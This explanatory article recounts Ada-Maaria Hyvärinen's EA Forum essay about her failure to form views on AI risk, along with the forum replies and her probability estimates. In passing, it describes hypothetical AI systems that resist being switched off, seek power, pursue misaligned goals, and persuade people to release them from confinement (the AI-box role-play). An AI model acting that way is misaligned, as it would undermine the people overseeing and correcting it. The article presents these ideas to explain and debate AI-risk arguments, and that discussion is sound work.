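# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's "How I failed to form views on AI safety" and the replies on the EA Forum

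## The post, its author and the argument she was assessing

"How I failed to form views on AI safety" is an essay by the Finnish data scientist Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen about reading the main arguments for AI risk without forming an opinion. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and AI safety is the work of preventing one. Hyvärinen posted the essay on 17 April 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It takes 40 to 48 minutes to read, according to two lists of entries to the Forum's *Community Builder Writing Contest*. By January 2025 the thread had 73 comments, some from professional safety researchers.

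Hyvärinen wrote the post to clear her own mind, then edited it so that others could understand people in her position. Near the top, she told anyone looking for new arguments about AI safety to read something else. She intended it for people who run EA groups and want to know how newcomers react to the arguments, and for people who were struggling to form an opinion themselves. The post won the $3,000 first prize in a contest organised by Akash Wasil, which had 53 entries. The judges were looking for good reasoning, so the prize was not a judgment on AI risk.

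Hyvärinen's title nearly reverses that of a post from earlier the same year, Neel Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. Nanda recalled hearing, when he entered the field, that newcomers should think the matter through for themselves instead of relying on smarter people. He found this so stressful that he nearly gave up. Whether or not Hyvärinen had that post in mind, she was writing about the same expectation, as someone who had not managed to meet it.

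Hyvärinen was well equipped to assess the argument. She has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, where her track combined algorithms with machine learning (ML), which means building programs by fitting statistical models to data instead of writing every rule by hand. She chose the track for the algorithms and at first disliked how messy ML was. She later specialised in language processing. In 2018 she finished her thesis and joined a large consulting company as an AI developer, and by the time of the essay she had five years of experience in AI, data science and ML. One of her tasks had been explaining to people why AI could not solve every problem.

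She was also a volunteer organiser at EA Finland. Hyvärinen (2023) wrote in *EA Finland* that the movement's Helsinki group had gone dormant before a student revived it in 2018, and that for a couple of years it was little more than a monthly discussion among about ten people. By 2021 it had grown enough to need some structure, and she organised the planning day that led members to divide up the work. She became a part-time employee in May 2022, a few weeks after posting the essay. She still described herself as "confused about AI safety" on her Forum profile in March 2026, though people often leave such lines unchanged for years.

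### Why AI risk matters so much in effective altruism

Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how large each problem is, how many people already work on it and whether more effort would help. This leads many of them to global health, and Hyvärinen herself was donating through GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. The same questions can lead to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. Someone who gives those future people much weight will take even a modest probability of extinction very seriously, and if few people are working on the problem, one more may make a large difference.

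The causes compete for money and people, and members feel that competition. Wise (2022), in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, described encountering the idea of AI risk in 2011 and disliking it, partly because it competed with an existing commitment to global health. Hyvärinen's introduction was gentler. She learned about EA mostly from the local meetups, and for some time did not know how many of the movement's leading figures took AI risk seriously. She wrote that if she had known, she might have decided that EA was not for her.

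### The argument in four premises

Writers put the case for AI risk in many ways, but the usual version rests on four claims:

1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do.
2. Such systems can come to exceed humans, up to superintelligence: an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.
3. Their goals will not match ours by default.
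4. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could take control away from humanity for good.

People often argue that AGI is possible because the human brain is already generally intelligent, so enough computing power should be able to reproduce it. The well-known "biological anchors" report tries to predict when this could happen by estimating how much computation it would take to train a neural network as large as a human brain to do highly consequential tasks. Ngo (2021), in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, summarised the report as concluding that this would probably become feasible within four decades, though the estimate was very uncertain. There is also no obvious reason why machines would stop at human level. AGIs could share information far faster than people can, and a group of them might outdo a group of humans on that advantage alone.

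The claim about goals depends on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The stock example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make paper clips. It might fully understand that its makers never wanted the whole planet turned into paper clips and carry on anyway, because understanding a wish is different from having the goal of fulfilling it.

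Orthogonality shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not that bad goals are likely. To argue that they are, safety researchers point to two difficulties in alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. Developers train many systems with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. The outer alignment problem is that it is hard to write a rule that captures everything people care about in a complex task. The inner alignment problem is that a system may learn the wrong goal even when the rule is right, because that goal also earned high scores during training.

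The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most final goals make power and survival useful, to get from wrong goals to lost control. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its classic statements. Neither a system built to cure a disease nor one built to make paper clips can do its job after someone has switched it off, and both could do more with more money and computers. Both therefore have a reason to resist interference, even without malice towards people. Ngo adds that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. An AI that was better than humans at those tasks could end up with that control.

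The list above assumes that AGIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. This assumption is easy to miss, but Ngo (2020) states it as a separate premise in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo expects such agents because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and the resulting goals will sometimes widen in scope. But one could imagine a very capable system that answers questions and has no goal beyond answering them. A participant in an early round of the course that Hyvärinen later took admitted to having assumed that any superintelligence must be trying to optimise the world for something, until they learned from Ngo's text that this wasn't logically necessary.

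Philosophers have since challenged instrumental convergence. The argument requires that advanced systems would actually seek power, and on a scale that disempowers humanity, which is a much stronger claim than the fairly weak one that power is useful for most goals. A system might have a reason to gain power and a better reason not to try, for instance because cooperating with people is easier. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) examines leading defences of the thesis, including a set of mathematical theorems, and concludes that none of them establishes the strong version. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals does not by itself show that AI systems would be catastrophically hard to shut down.

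These criticisms leave the thesis poorly supported but do not refute it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point about earlier work of this kind, and adds that nobody had yet found a satisfactory general way to state the claim formally, let alone prove it. All three papers came out after Hyvärinen's essay. She assessed the informal argument presented in books and blog posts, and ended up accepting that a powerful AI would be hard to make safe but doubting that anyone would build AGI.

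### How she came to write it

The essay opens in 2016, at a role-playing convention where Hyvärinen, then a student, played a hacker who lets a superintelligent AI out of its confinement. The organisers explained afterwards that the game was based on a real thought experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had devised it to show that a smarter-than-human AI could persuade people to release it from any container. She wondered why anyone would have assumed otherwise, and thought that luckily there was no need to worry about it in practice. Talk of doomsday AI mostly amused her in those years. She and her fellow students, encouraged by their professors, took seriously the dangers of biased data, military and surveillance uses, and job losses.

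She joined the revived EA group in 2018. A philosophy student was the first member to bring up AI risk with her, and said that people in EA had mixed feelings about AI. Over lunch, she spent an hour explaining to the student how machine learning works. In 2019 another philosophy student asked whether she had read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than humans, and recommended the papers of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. She looked up Christiano and found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on practical ways machine learning systems can go wrong. She borrowed Bostrom's book from the library but soon gave up, and told people at the next meetup that she would worry about people misusing AI instead.

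For about two years Hyvärinen kept finding reasons not to settle the question. Then she noticed that other members were relying on her doubts. One told her they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and did not seem to think the risk important. This worried her because she did not want to drive anyone away from a subject that might turn out to matter. In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why so many people in EA were concerned. She might be convinced, or she might find the crux, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they revised it.

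She finished *Superintelligence* this time and went on to *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that learn what people value by observing them. Friends also sent her blog posts. She then signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course run online from Cambridge. Until about 2020, newcomers were usually told to read through a forum of technical posts or talk to researchers, and the course was meant to be a more orderly introduction. Ngo designed the curriculum, which had eight weeks of readings and a final project. Participants met in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, for an hour and a half each week. The first half of the course covered the arguments for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions, with a week on governance at the end.

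Hyvärinen probably took the round that ran from January to March 2022. Eight EA Finland volunteers took part, and she wrote that there were hundreds of participants, while an earlier round had about 150. She later estimated that it took each volunteer five to seven hours a week, enough to slow down EA Finland's other activities.

A conversation in 2022 at the group's career club prompted Hyvärinen to write the essay. She and two others were arguing about mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one their makers intended. She asked why people believed it was possible to build safe AI at all. A friend took her to mean that AI would destroy humanity within a few decades and that nobody could do anything about it. That was not what she meant, but she could not explain what she did mean. The next day she messaged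 the friend about how strange the discussion had left her feeling, and then started writing to find out why.

She acknowledged that she had had little contact with people who work on AI safety for a living. Her knowledge of the community came from the Finnish group, online reading, one virtual EA conference and the course. By "AI safety enthusiasts" she mostly meant people in EA who think the subject is very important and may be considering a career in it. She translated most of the remarks she quotes freely from Finnish, and she warned that others might remember the older events differently.

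## What it meant to have no view

Someone who says they have no view on AI risk may think the claim is false but not want to say so, or may be unsure whether it is true. They may also not understand why other people believe it, or may be avoiding the question. These states don't always occur together, since a person can understand why someone believes a claim and still reject it. Hyvärinen was in all four at different times, and *How I failed to form views on AI safety* doesn't always make clear which one she is describing.

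As a student, Hyvärinen thought that people who feared doomsday AI did not realise it was just statistics and programming, and in 2019 she told a philosophy student in the EA group that she did not believe in AI risk. She then mostly avoided the question until 2021, when she finished *Superintelligence* and told someone that AI risk was not a real problem, though thinking about solutions could be fun.

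By 2022 Hyvärinen was uncertain, but it bothered her more that she still did not understand why other people were convinced. She knew most of the arguments, at least on the surface. Yet when she talked to friends with similar degrees, she could not work out what they were assuming, so she could not tell whether she disagreed with them. This is harder to fix than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who is merely unsure can ask what evidence would settle the matter, but Hyvärinen could not find where she and her friends differed.

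### Three reasons not to decide

After giving up on *Superintelligence* in 2019, Hyvärinen started saying that she knew too little about AI safety to have an opinion. This was partly true, since the people who worried about it had read a book that she had not. Pleading ignorance also let her think, without inconsistency, that much of EA made sense and only this part did not. Looking back, she thought she had done this on purpose. She was never very happy with the excuse, because she could obviously have learned more by reading, and it started to seem untruthful as she became more involved in EA.

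She then told herself that, whether or not AI risk was important, she was not good enough to work on it. Material from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good, reinforced this belief. Its career stories featured exceptional people, and some of its advice aimed to move only 10 to 20 people in the world into a field. She guessed that the site wanted to change perhaps 500 careers, and hers could hardly be among the 500 most important. One of its podcast episodes convinced her that AI safety required a PhD from a particular group at a top university, which made her a bit sad but also relieved. Another student in her group concluded from the same part of the episode that a motivated person didn't need a PhD at all.

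Even if Hyvärinen had been right about her abilities, they were a poor reason to have no opinion. Plenty of people think cancer is important without being able to do cancer research. But when a movement mostly discusses problems as possible careers, it is easy to confuse whether a problem matters with whether you could work on it. One commenter, who had studied psychology, reported having the same block for quite a few months, and worried that telling people they need a PhD from a top university gives everyone else permission not to care. Hyvärinen dropped the excuse when she noticed that people around her were forming opinions strong enough to shape their careers, and that they were not much more intelligent or mathematically talented than she was.

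Her remaining way to avoid the problem was to worry about something else. In 2019 she worried about the misuse of AI, until she accepted that one danger does not rule out another. Later she worried about biological risk. She reasoned that pandemics clearly happen and some laboratory was bound to be careless, so this seemed far more likely to threaten humanity than AI did. Then she remembered that she was not a biologist, and found it alarming that existential risks seemed likely to her only when she had no expertise in them. She thought some biologists might have doubts about biological risk that they did not want to share, as she did about AI.

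She briefly wondered whether everyone who believes in existential risks believes only in the ones they don't understand, but later decided this was clearly wrong. The pattern in her own case has at least two possible explanations. Expertise might help a person see through exaggerated fears, or working with today's AI systems might make it hard to imagine very different ones. She could not tell which from the pattern alone, but it gave her a reason to study the one risk she was equipped to judge, which was partly why she finally read up on AI.

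### Two meanings of "AI"

For a while Hyvärinen had a theory that made it easier to put off the question. The AI she read about in EA seemed to have little in common with the AI she worked on, so perhaps the word stood for two different concepts, which she named "AI (work)" and "AI (EA)". AI (work) was neat but limited, and building it meant worrying about training data, algorithms and how to connect it to other software. AI (EA) was powerful and dangerous, and the only limit anyone seemed to mention was computing power. It would become superhuman once computers could simulate a human brain.

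If the theory was right, her experience with AI (work) did not count, so she naturally knew little about AI (EA) and was not needed there. She couldn't rule out that someone would build AI (EA) one day, and she did not object to other people working on it. They seemed very confident about what it would be like, so she could leave it to them.

Then she saw an advertisement for a three-week ML bootcamp for people interested in AI safety. Participants would learn, among other things, PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. This sounded very much like her daily work. The organisers evidently thought that skills she already had were relevant to AI safety, which made little sense if the two kinds of AI were unrelated. She concluded that at least the strict version of her theory was wrong.

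The bootcamp advertisement shows that some people in AI safety expected present-day ML to matter, so Hyvärinen could no longer say that the subject was outside her field. But it does not show that they were right, or that a future AGI would share the limits she met at work. In 2022 she still found it difficult to think about anything between her daily projects and the futuristic scenarios, because she did not know which assumptions carried over.

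### Taking part as someone else

Reading and discussion should have remedied Hyvärinen's ignorance, and for a time they seemed to. When she began the AGISF course, she reacted strongly to the readings and judged them either trivially true or irrelevant, and she was quiet in her group's first meetings. As the weeks went by she talked more, and her friends in EA Finland asked her less often to read things and more often to write down her own thoughts.

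After the meetings, Hyvärinen felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realized from this that she had stopped taking part as herself, perhaps long before, and was speaking as a version of herself she called "me but AI safety compatible". This version of her knew the slang, easily compared machine learning with human learning, was relaxed about what future systems might be able to do, and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. She thought people in the field would like her more if she were really like this.

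She pointed out that most people behave a bit differently in different company, and the mode was useful. Without it, she would have found it much harder to talk to AI safety enthusiasts, who might not want to deal with her uncertainty all the time. But she could not easily reach her own intuitions while she was in it. If somebody made a good point, she revised what the persona would say next time without changing her actual opinion. That would explain how she could spend weeks discussing the arguments and learn a good deal, yet get no closer to a view. She decided to look for someone who would talk to her knowing about the mode, and who would put up with views that were messy and probably not very pleasant to follow.

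Oliver Sourbut, who had facilitated a group in the latest round of the course, suggested in the comments that more sceptical discussion might have helped. Sourbut had encouraged participants to question everything, because many of the arguments were speculative or relied on ill-defined terms, and even the rigorous material depended on assumptions worth checking. The group had seemed to engage honestly. Sourbut also told Hyvärinen that messy views were appropriate when so much was uncertain.

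Hyvärinen replied that everyone she had talked to about AI safety, including her own facilitator, would agree that scepticism is important. One problem was that, with five texts to discuss at a meeting, each participant had only about three minutes per text. The more important problem was that a participant can perform scepticism. Newcomers may gather that they are supposed to think critically, on their own, and then arrive at roughly the same conclusions as everyone else. A facilitator who does not know a participant cannot tell whether they are raising objections to meet that expectation or because they are really confused.

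She had seen something similar in mathematics. One of her professors found that students who had understood nothing asked no questions, because they did not understand enough to ask a good one. So he announced that "I did not understand anything" counted as a valid question. This helped somewhat, though she still often kept quiet.

Sourbut agreed that expecting people to reach the approved conclusions was a terrible failure, and thought it less excusable in AI safety than in undergraduate mathematics, where the professor is almost always right. Hyvärinen replied that her lecturers had tried to make students forget that the professor is almost always right. One of them said that a student who finishes a proof without using all the assumptions has either made a mistake or found something very important. As an EA organiser, she wanted people to feel the same freedom, but found this hard to achieve.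 When she taught children to program and asked if they thought their program worked, they usually suspected a trick.

Encouraging doubt is probably worthwhile, but people who run such courses cannot tell whether it has worked by counting objections. Hyvärinen's only evidence is her own experience. Sourbut may well have been right about the people in that other group, but by Hyvärinen's account Sourbut would have had no way to know.

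### Motives on both sides

Some people suspected Hyvärinen of motivated reasoning, or choosing her conclusion before looking at the facts. She agreed that she had motives, but some of them were reasons to believe in AI risk. If the risk was real, it would be an "awfully convenient" cause for her, because it was hugely important and few people outside the community understood it. There was also money for reasonable projects, people she admired worked on it, and the field needed people with her training. She would probably have tried to change jobs. She even thought she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and be convinced, on a deep and rational level, that humanity was in danger.

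Being convinced that AI is a serious risk would also have had drawbacks for Hyvärinen. She would have had to conclude that nearly everyone who had taught her about AI, and nearly everyone she worked with, was wrong. Most of her friends outside EA would probably not have taken her seriously.

But she was most afraid of concluding that AI risk was not a priority. That would mean a movement devoted to reason and evidence had made an enormous mistake and was getting more wrong each year as the cause grew. She would have to wonder what else it had got wrong. Whenever she dealt with someone in EA, she would have to choose between being dishonest and saying something that might ruin their cooperation. She thought she might leave the movement altogether, which she did not want to do. She wrote that because of this fear, she did not really want to make up her mind.

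She tested part of this fear by asking her EA friends what they would think if she gave up on the question and treated AI safety as unimportant by default. After talking with them for a few hours, she learned that they would still want her as a friend and in the group, at least unless she began working against AI safety, and that they would not be very surprised. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came mainly from herself.

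Wise's case is simpler, because the motives were all against taking up AI risk. It competed with global health, and it seemed to offer only one concrete thing to do, which was to donate to MIRI, a small research institute. Wise did not spell these reasons out at the time. Hyvärinen had motives on both sides, which may be why she stayed undecided for so long.

Hyvärinen's motives affect how much others should infer from her indecision. If she was likely to remain undecided whatever the arguments were like, her indecision is weak evidence of how good they are. The same is true of the conviction of people whose friends and jobs depend on the cause. None of these motives are evidence about AI risk itself, because a convenient belief can still be true and people can be afraid to reject a false claim.

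Her fear also went further than the logic required, because a mistaken priority would not be enough to show that EA's whole approach was broken. EA's case for working on AI needs only a modest probability of catastrophe, so the movement could have been reasonable to take the risk seriously even if AI never turned out to be dangerous. A sound method can also produce a bad answer when there is little evidence. Still, a mistake this large would certainly be a reason to examine the approach.

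### Whether she needed a view

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AGI safety, replied that Hyvärinen should ideally work on something else. He said there was plenty of other important work, most of which did not require her to decide whether AI risk was real. He also did not think an organiser needed an opinion. She could tell people that she had thought about the matter a fair amount without reaching a satisfactory conclusion, and let them choose whether to look into it. He added that she could say, if she liked, that a senior AGI safety person had given her permission to have no view and not feel embarrassed.

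Another commenter disagreed, saying that many people with ML knowledge had never thought hard about the question, and that Hyvärinen had examined how persuasive the arguments were more rigorously than anyone else the commenter had read. The commenter thought it would be valuable for her to keep going, because she might uncover assumptions that the safety community had failed to state or find flaws in the arguments.

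Linch, a regular commenter on the Forum, thought Irving's advice was very likely right for Hyvärinen and probably best for the world, but regretted what it implied about EA. Linch remembered people arguing much more aggressively about which causes mattered, but admitted that this memory might be nostalgic. Irving replied that Hyvärinen had already spent a lot of time on the question. Irving argued that there must be some amount of effort after which nobody should be sad that the arguing has stopped, and that they could only disagree about how much effort that was.

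DaneelO, who was posting for the first time, objected to the word "permission" because it sounded cultish to need a senior person's approval to think or feel something. DaneelO suggested that Hyvärinen instead say that the arguments did not convince her personally, that many others disagreed, and that people should read up and decide for themselves. Irving agreed that the line read badly and explained that it was a joke, meant for anyone who asked why Hyvärinen wasn't deferring to others, which DaneelO accepted.

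Irving and the commenter who wanted Hyvärinen to continue were mostly answering different questions. Irving was thinking about what she needed in order to do useful work and be comfortable, and the advice seems right on that point. The other commenter was thinking about what everyone else could learn from her. That is a good reason for somebody with her background to pursue the question of AI safety, but it doesn't oblige her to.

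Hyvärinen thanked Irving for the permission but said she was not ready to give up. Given her training, she thought AI was still the existential risk she had the best chance of understanding in detail, and that understanding it would help her compare causes. When another commenter asked why she bothered if she was not drawn to a career in the field, she added that she was worried by how hard the argument was to understand. She also found it very annoying not to know what had convinced other people in a movement they all cared about.

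Hyvärinen also believed that people who try to do good without knowing what they are doing can cause a lot of damage. So until she knew how important AI safety was, she let herself care "only about estimating its importance". She wondered whether this was a form of risk aversion, and whether it might be what really separated her from the enthusiasts, who often said that doing the most good means accepting uncertainty. But she would not adopt a belief just to avoid looking timid.

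A commenter named colin doubted that Hyvärinen lacked views. Based on what she had written, colin listed beliefs she seemed to hold about AGI and its dangers, and said that this amounted to holding loose beliefs and accepting some risk. She had no view on whether safe AI was possible, what work would help, or how AI compared with other causes, but colin thought people working on AI safety did not know the answers to the first two either. Hyvärinen replied that colin had not got her beliefs quite right, because she doubted that humans would ever create AGI. Her correction lends some support to colin's larger point, since that doubt is itself a view about AGI. She lacked an overall judgment of how much AI risk mattered.

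### Relying on other people

Hyvärinen could have deferred on that judgment, adopting a view because people she trusted held it. Most people form most of their beliefs about technical subjects this way. Nanda had defended deference on the EA Forum on 7 March 2022, less than six weeks before Hyvärinen's essay appeared.

Nanda had understood the advice to form an "inside view" as a demand that he work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. Working on something because smart people endorsed it felt low-status. It helped him to learn that he could act before he had settled these questions. He took a year out for three research internships, knowing that he could still go into finance afterwards, and his opinions developed as he worked. When he wrote his post, he had been doing safety research full-time for over a year and was still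 very confused.

He came to think it was a weak argument for independent views that they are more likely to be true, because one can easily find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their opinions. He valued his own views mainly because they kept him motivated and made his research better. They could also help a community notice its mistakes, but he would not spend more than 5% of his effort on that. Like Irving, he thought that community builders could do without a view on hard technical questions, since their job was to help other people form theirs.

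Deferring to others, as Nanda did, would have spared Hyvärinen some worry, but her position was different. Nanda already found the basic argument plausible when he entered the field, so deferring let him get on with work he was inclined to do anyway. Hyvärinen would have had to defer against her own judgment, and it was not obvious whom she should defer to. The EA writers she respected thought AI risk was crucial, while the professors and colleagues who had taught her about AI did not. Nanda suggests asking whether experts would find out if they were wrong, as mathematicians do when a proof fails. Neither of her groups had that kind of feedback in 2022 on whether AGI would be built and prove dangerous.

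Nanda also warns that deference can be self-reinforcing. If one person works on a problem because a friend thinks it matters, a third may see two believers and become more confident than either. Doubt was spreading in a similar way in Hyvärinen's group, where members relied on her scepticism while she was avoiding the question herself. To avoid this, Nanda separates what he believes on his own from what he believes after taking other people's views into account, and says which one he is sharing. The wording DaneelO suggested would have done much the same for Hyvärinen by telling listeners that she was unconvinced and that her opinion should not settle the matter for them.

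## Which premises she accepted and which she doubted

Hyvärinen's essay gives no overall estimate of AI risk, but in the comments she agreed to estimate its parts. Otto Barten, who was convinced of the risk, suggested multiplying three probabilities: that people build AGI within 100 years, that AGI leads to superintelligence, and that superintelligence destroys humanity. The second and third each assume that the step before has happened. Barten's last step covers both the wrong goals and the loss of control in the four-premise argument.

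Barten guessed 50%, 70% and 40%, and admitted having little basis for the figures. Hyvärinen did not enjoy giving such estimates, but thought she could at least use them later to see whether she had changed her mind.

| | AGI within 100 years | AGI leads to superintelligence | Superintelligence destroys humanity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barten | 50% | 70% | 40% | 14% |
| Hyvärinen | 1% | 99% | 80% | 0.8% |
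| Hyvärinen, with Barten's first figure | 50% | 99% | 80% | 40% |

Barten's total is almost 18 times Hyvärinen's, and the whole difference comes from the first column. If Hyvärinen had changed her mind only about AGI, her total would have risen to about 40%, nearly three times Barten's. So the crux was whether anyone would build AGI, as Barten noticed at once.

Hyvärinen never gave 40% as an estimate, and relying on it would be a mistake. Her 80% was a spontaneous guess, and she said it was hard to estimate without knowing what kind of superintelligence they were discussing. But the crux does not depend on that guess, because even if she had accepted both of Barten's later figures, her 1% would have kept the total below 0.3%.

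With about eight billion people alive, her 0.8% chance of AI killing everyone amounts to some 63 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. A person could accept all her figures and still consider AI safety a priority, if the work could lower the risk. Hyvärinen did not draw that conclusion. She could not see why AI should be much more likely than a pandemic to destroy humanity, and she had found it hard to learn where anyone's estimates came from.

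The median machine learning researcher in one large survey appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, according to AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. Hyvärinen's total is far below that. But her figures imply a 79% chance that AGI would destroy humanity if it arrived, which is much more pessimistic than the typical researcher's view unless most researchers also thought AGI very unlikely.

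### Whether anyone will build AGI

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Hyvärinen wrote that she was fairly sure deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would not result in AGI on its own. She called this a gut feeling, which she had before reading Russell's *Human Compatible*, where he says the same. She did not think AGI was impossible. Barten asked whether she doubted that it would ever come or only that it would come within a century. She answered that the chance had to be higher over a longer period, since the task does not get harder with time. She was very pessimistic about anything like current methods leading to AGI, and did not completely understand why so many people in AI safety disagreed.

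Barten objected that computers were already relatively close to the necessary power, so what people lacked was the right algorithms. Nobody knew whether or when someone would find them, but with thousands of people looking, Barten thought it overconfident to be 99% certain that they would all fail for a hundred years. This is a good objection, because someone who doesn't know what is missing can hardly be sure that nobody will find it. Hyvärinen said she understood the point but thought that algorithms were not the only obstacle, since as a data scientist she tended to think about the data.

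Her argument starts from the premise that a machine learning model cannot learn patterns that its training data does not contain. She distinguished this from the claim that a model can only do things it has seen direct examples of, which she called obviously untrue. When Barten asked what data an AGI would lack, she found her intuition harder to explain than she had expected, and gave the example of an automatic doctor.

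The system would take in information about a patient and return a diagnosis. Patients could supply some of the information themselves, by taking photographs or measuring their temperature. But a doctor also feels whether a joint is moving normally, and nobody records what that feels like. To collect such data, doctors would have to wear gloves that tracked their hands during examinations, and someone would have to store the measurements with each doctor's interpretation. Online shops collect data on what people buy without any extra effort, but much of the data that would be useful elsewhere is not so easy to collect. A lot of the existing data is disorganised and unlabelled, and it can be hard to label afterwards.

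Barten replied that people do not learn medicine like this. They first acquire general intelligence, somehow, and can then pick up a new task from a few examples. An AGI could do the same, and could gather whatever it needed by searching online for recordings, filming healthy joints or even sending a robot to feel them. Barten conceded that the AI of 2022 could not plan such a project or really understand the request, but thought the chance of success was at least tens of percent given a century of work and investment.

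Hyvärinen agreed that her example was not great and that general intelligence could make up for missing data. She conceded more than she needed to, because Barten had explained how an AGI could learn about joints once it existed, while she was also worried about the data needed to build one. Barten later granted that getting to general intelligence was the difficult part, "also regarding data", and that nobody could know beforehand how much data, or what kind, it would take.

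They also nearly agreed on whether text alone could produce general intelligence. Hyvärinen still felt that no amount of data from a single source, such as text, could do so, though she pointed out that self-driving cars already combined several sources. Barten thought text alone could well be insufficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had failed at simple requests such as leaving every odd row of an answer empty. But language models kept improving as developers made them larger, and nobody had found the point where this stopped. Barten did not expect larger models alone to reach AGI, but was bothered that no one could rule it out.

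GPT-3 had also come up in Hyvärinen's exchange with a commenter named Caleb, who took it as strong support for the idea that AI would one day be much smarter than people. He guessed, rather self-mockingly, that AI might be doing competent AI research in 20 years. Hyvärinen was fascinated by GPT-3 too, but by how many properties of language could be captured with statistics. Its makers had taken a fairly simple idea and used a huge amount of data. She did not see this as a direct step towards an AI that automates science, because she felt that the available training data did not capture "doing science well". She added that she should think more about what the difference was.

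Some of this caution came from her work, which included estimating whether current technology could solve a client's problem within given constraints. In such estimates, it is better to promise too little than too much. She recognised that predicting what AI might ever be able to do requires a different attitude, and said she tried to be less conservative than she naturally was.

Another commenter asked how sure she was about deep learning. The commenter suggested that developers might reach AGI by combining existing methods, such as training on huge amounts of unlabelled data, adding memory, generating new tasks automatically and having systems play against themselves. Hyvärinen replied that she was still fairly sure. She asked whether combining models had made them better or more general in the commenter's experience, since her intuition was the opposite, especially in language processing.

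The commenter colin suggested that if every other approach failed, people could still create an AGI by simulating a human brain on a computer. This assumes that intelligence is entirely a matter of computation and that computers will keep getting more powerful. Colin did not claim that it would happen soon, so the argument does more to show that AGI is possible than that it will come within a century. Hyvärinen's worry about data also still applies, because people would first have to measure a brain in enough detail to simulate it.

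In her last reply to Barten, Hyvärinen said her opinions kept changing, which she thought was probably good for her. She still believed that a fixed collection of text was not enough. But she thought a model trained on text might learn to connect words to real objects by talking with people, and that a rich enough model might not need many such connections. She worried that she was now thinking of the model too much as a person. Barten had wondered whether the two of them differed in imagination, but Hyvärinen suspected they differed in how readily they believed someone would build what people can imagine.

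### From AGI to catastrophe

Someone can consistently think that AGI is very unlikely and that it would soon exceed humans if it did arrive. Hyvärinen found Russell credible on the second point, because faster communication alone could let a team of AGIs outperform a human team, even if none of them was smarter than a person. That is a fairly low bar, so she could put the probability at 99%. She thought the superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which seemed to her to have almost no limits on its technology, was much less likely.

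This makes her third figure harder to interpret. She can multiply her 80% by her 99% only if both apply to the same systems, including a team of AGIs that is only somewhat better than a human team. If she was picturing something closer to Bostrom's machine when she said 80%, her 99% should have been lower.

She had better reasons for expecting such systems to be dangerous than for the exact number. She had found it hard to get even narrow models to do what she wanted. She would not board a spaceship steered by an ML system, because she had no idea how anyone could prove that the system was doing its job. Steering a spaceship is still much easier than doing "what humans want", which people find hard to define. She did not believe that an intelligent system would acquire human values just by becoming good at something else.

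Her reading on AI safety had changed her mind about at least one argument. Her university's most popular online course dismissed the example of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips, on the grounds that a system clever enough to defeat anyone who interfered with it would also be clever enough to realise that we do not want this. Hyvärinen remembered when she would have found this argument fairly sensible. Now it annoyed her, and she planned to ask the professor responsible why the course included it.

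The course's claim that such a system would understand us was probably correct, but understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. A swindler, for example, understands that the victim wants to keep the money. Developers might try to train a system to act on its understanding of people's wishes, but they would then be working on alignment, which the course had assumed would be solved without deliberate work.

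### Whether anyone can make AI safe

Hyvärinen was so pessimistic about alignment that she did not see why people in the field thought safe AI was possible. She allowed that it might be possible in theory, as long as nobody had proved that the properties of a safe system contradict each other, but ML systems often perform worse in practice than theory allows. She also reasoned that a safe AGI must be harder to build than an AGI because it is a special case of one. It follows only that a safe AGI cannot be easier to build. How much harder it is, if at all, depends on how hard alignment is.

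One commenter replied that if safety was hard or impossible, the risk from AI must be quite high, and AI safety would be very important but unfortunately intractable. Hyvärinen said the commenter had understood her the same way her friend at the career club had. She thought safe AI was hard, but not impossible. She said the resulting danger depended on how much power people gave to AI systems, and some of the damage might come from misuse instead.

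The commenter's inference is sound once AGI exists, and it is consistent with Hyvärinen's own figure of 80%. But it doesn't show how likely AGI is, so she could expect alignment to fail and still put the overall risk below 1%. It also doesn't make all work against the risk hopeless, because even if nobody can make a powerful system safe, people can still try to prevent anyone from building it or relying on it. Hyvärinen told colin that this was why she found it easier to understand the case for AI governance, which works on the rules and institutions around AI.

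### Dangers that do not need AGI

Barten's three factors describe only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so Hyvärinen's 0.8% was not her estimate of AI risk as a whole. She told Barten that powerful systems without general intelligence could also pose significant risks, and she told colin that relying heavily on strong but unsafe systems could be an existential risk whether or not they used AI. Near the end of the exchange with Barten, she concluded that anyone who thinks narrow systems can be dangerous should take AI risk more seriously, because people are more likely to build either advanced narrow AI or AGI than to build AGI specifically.

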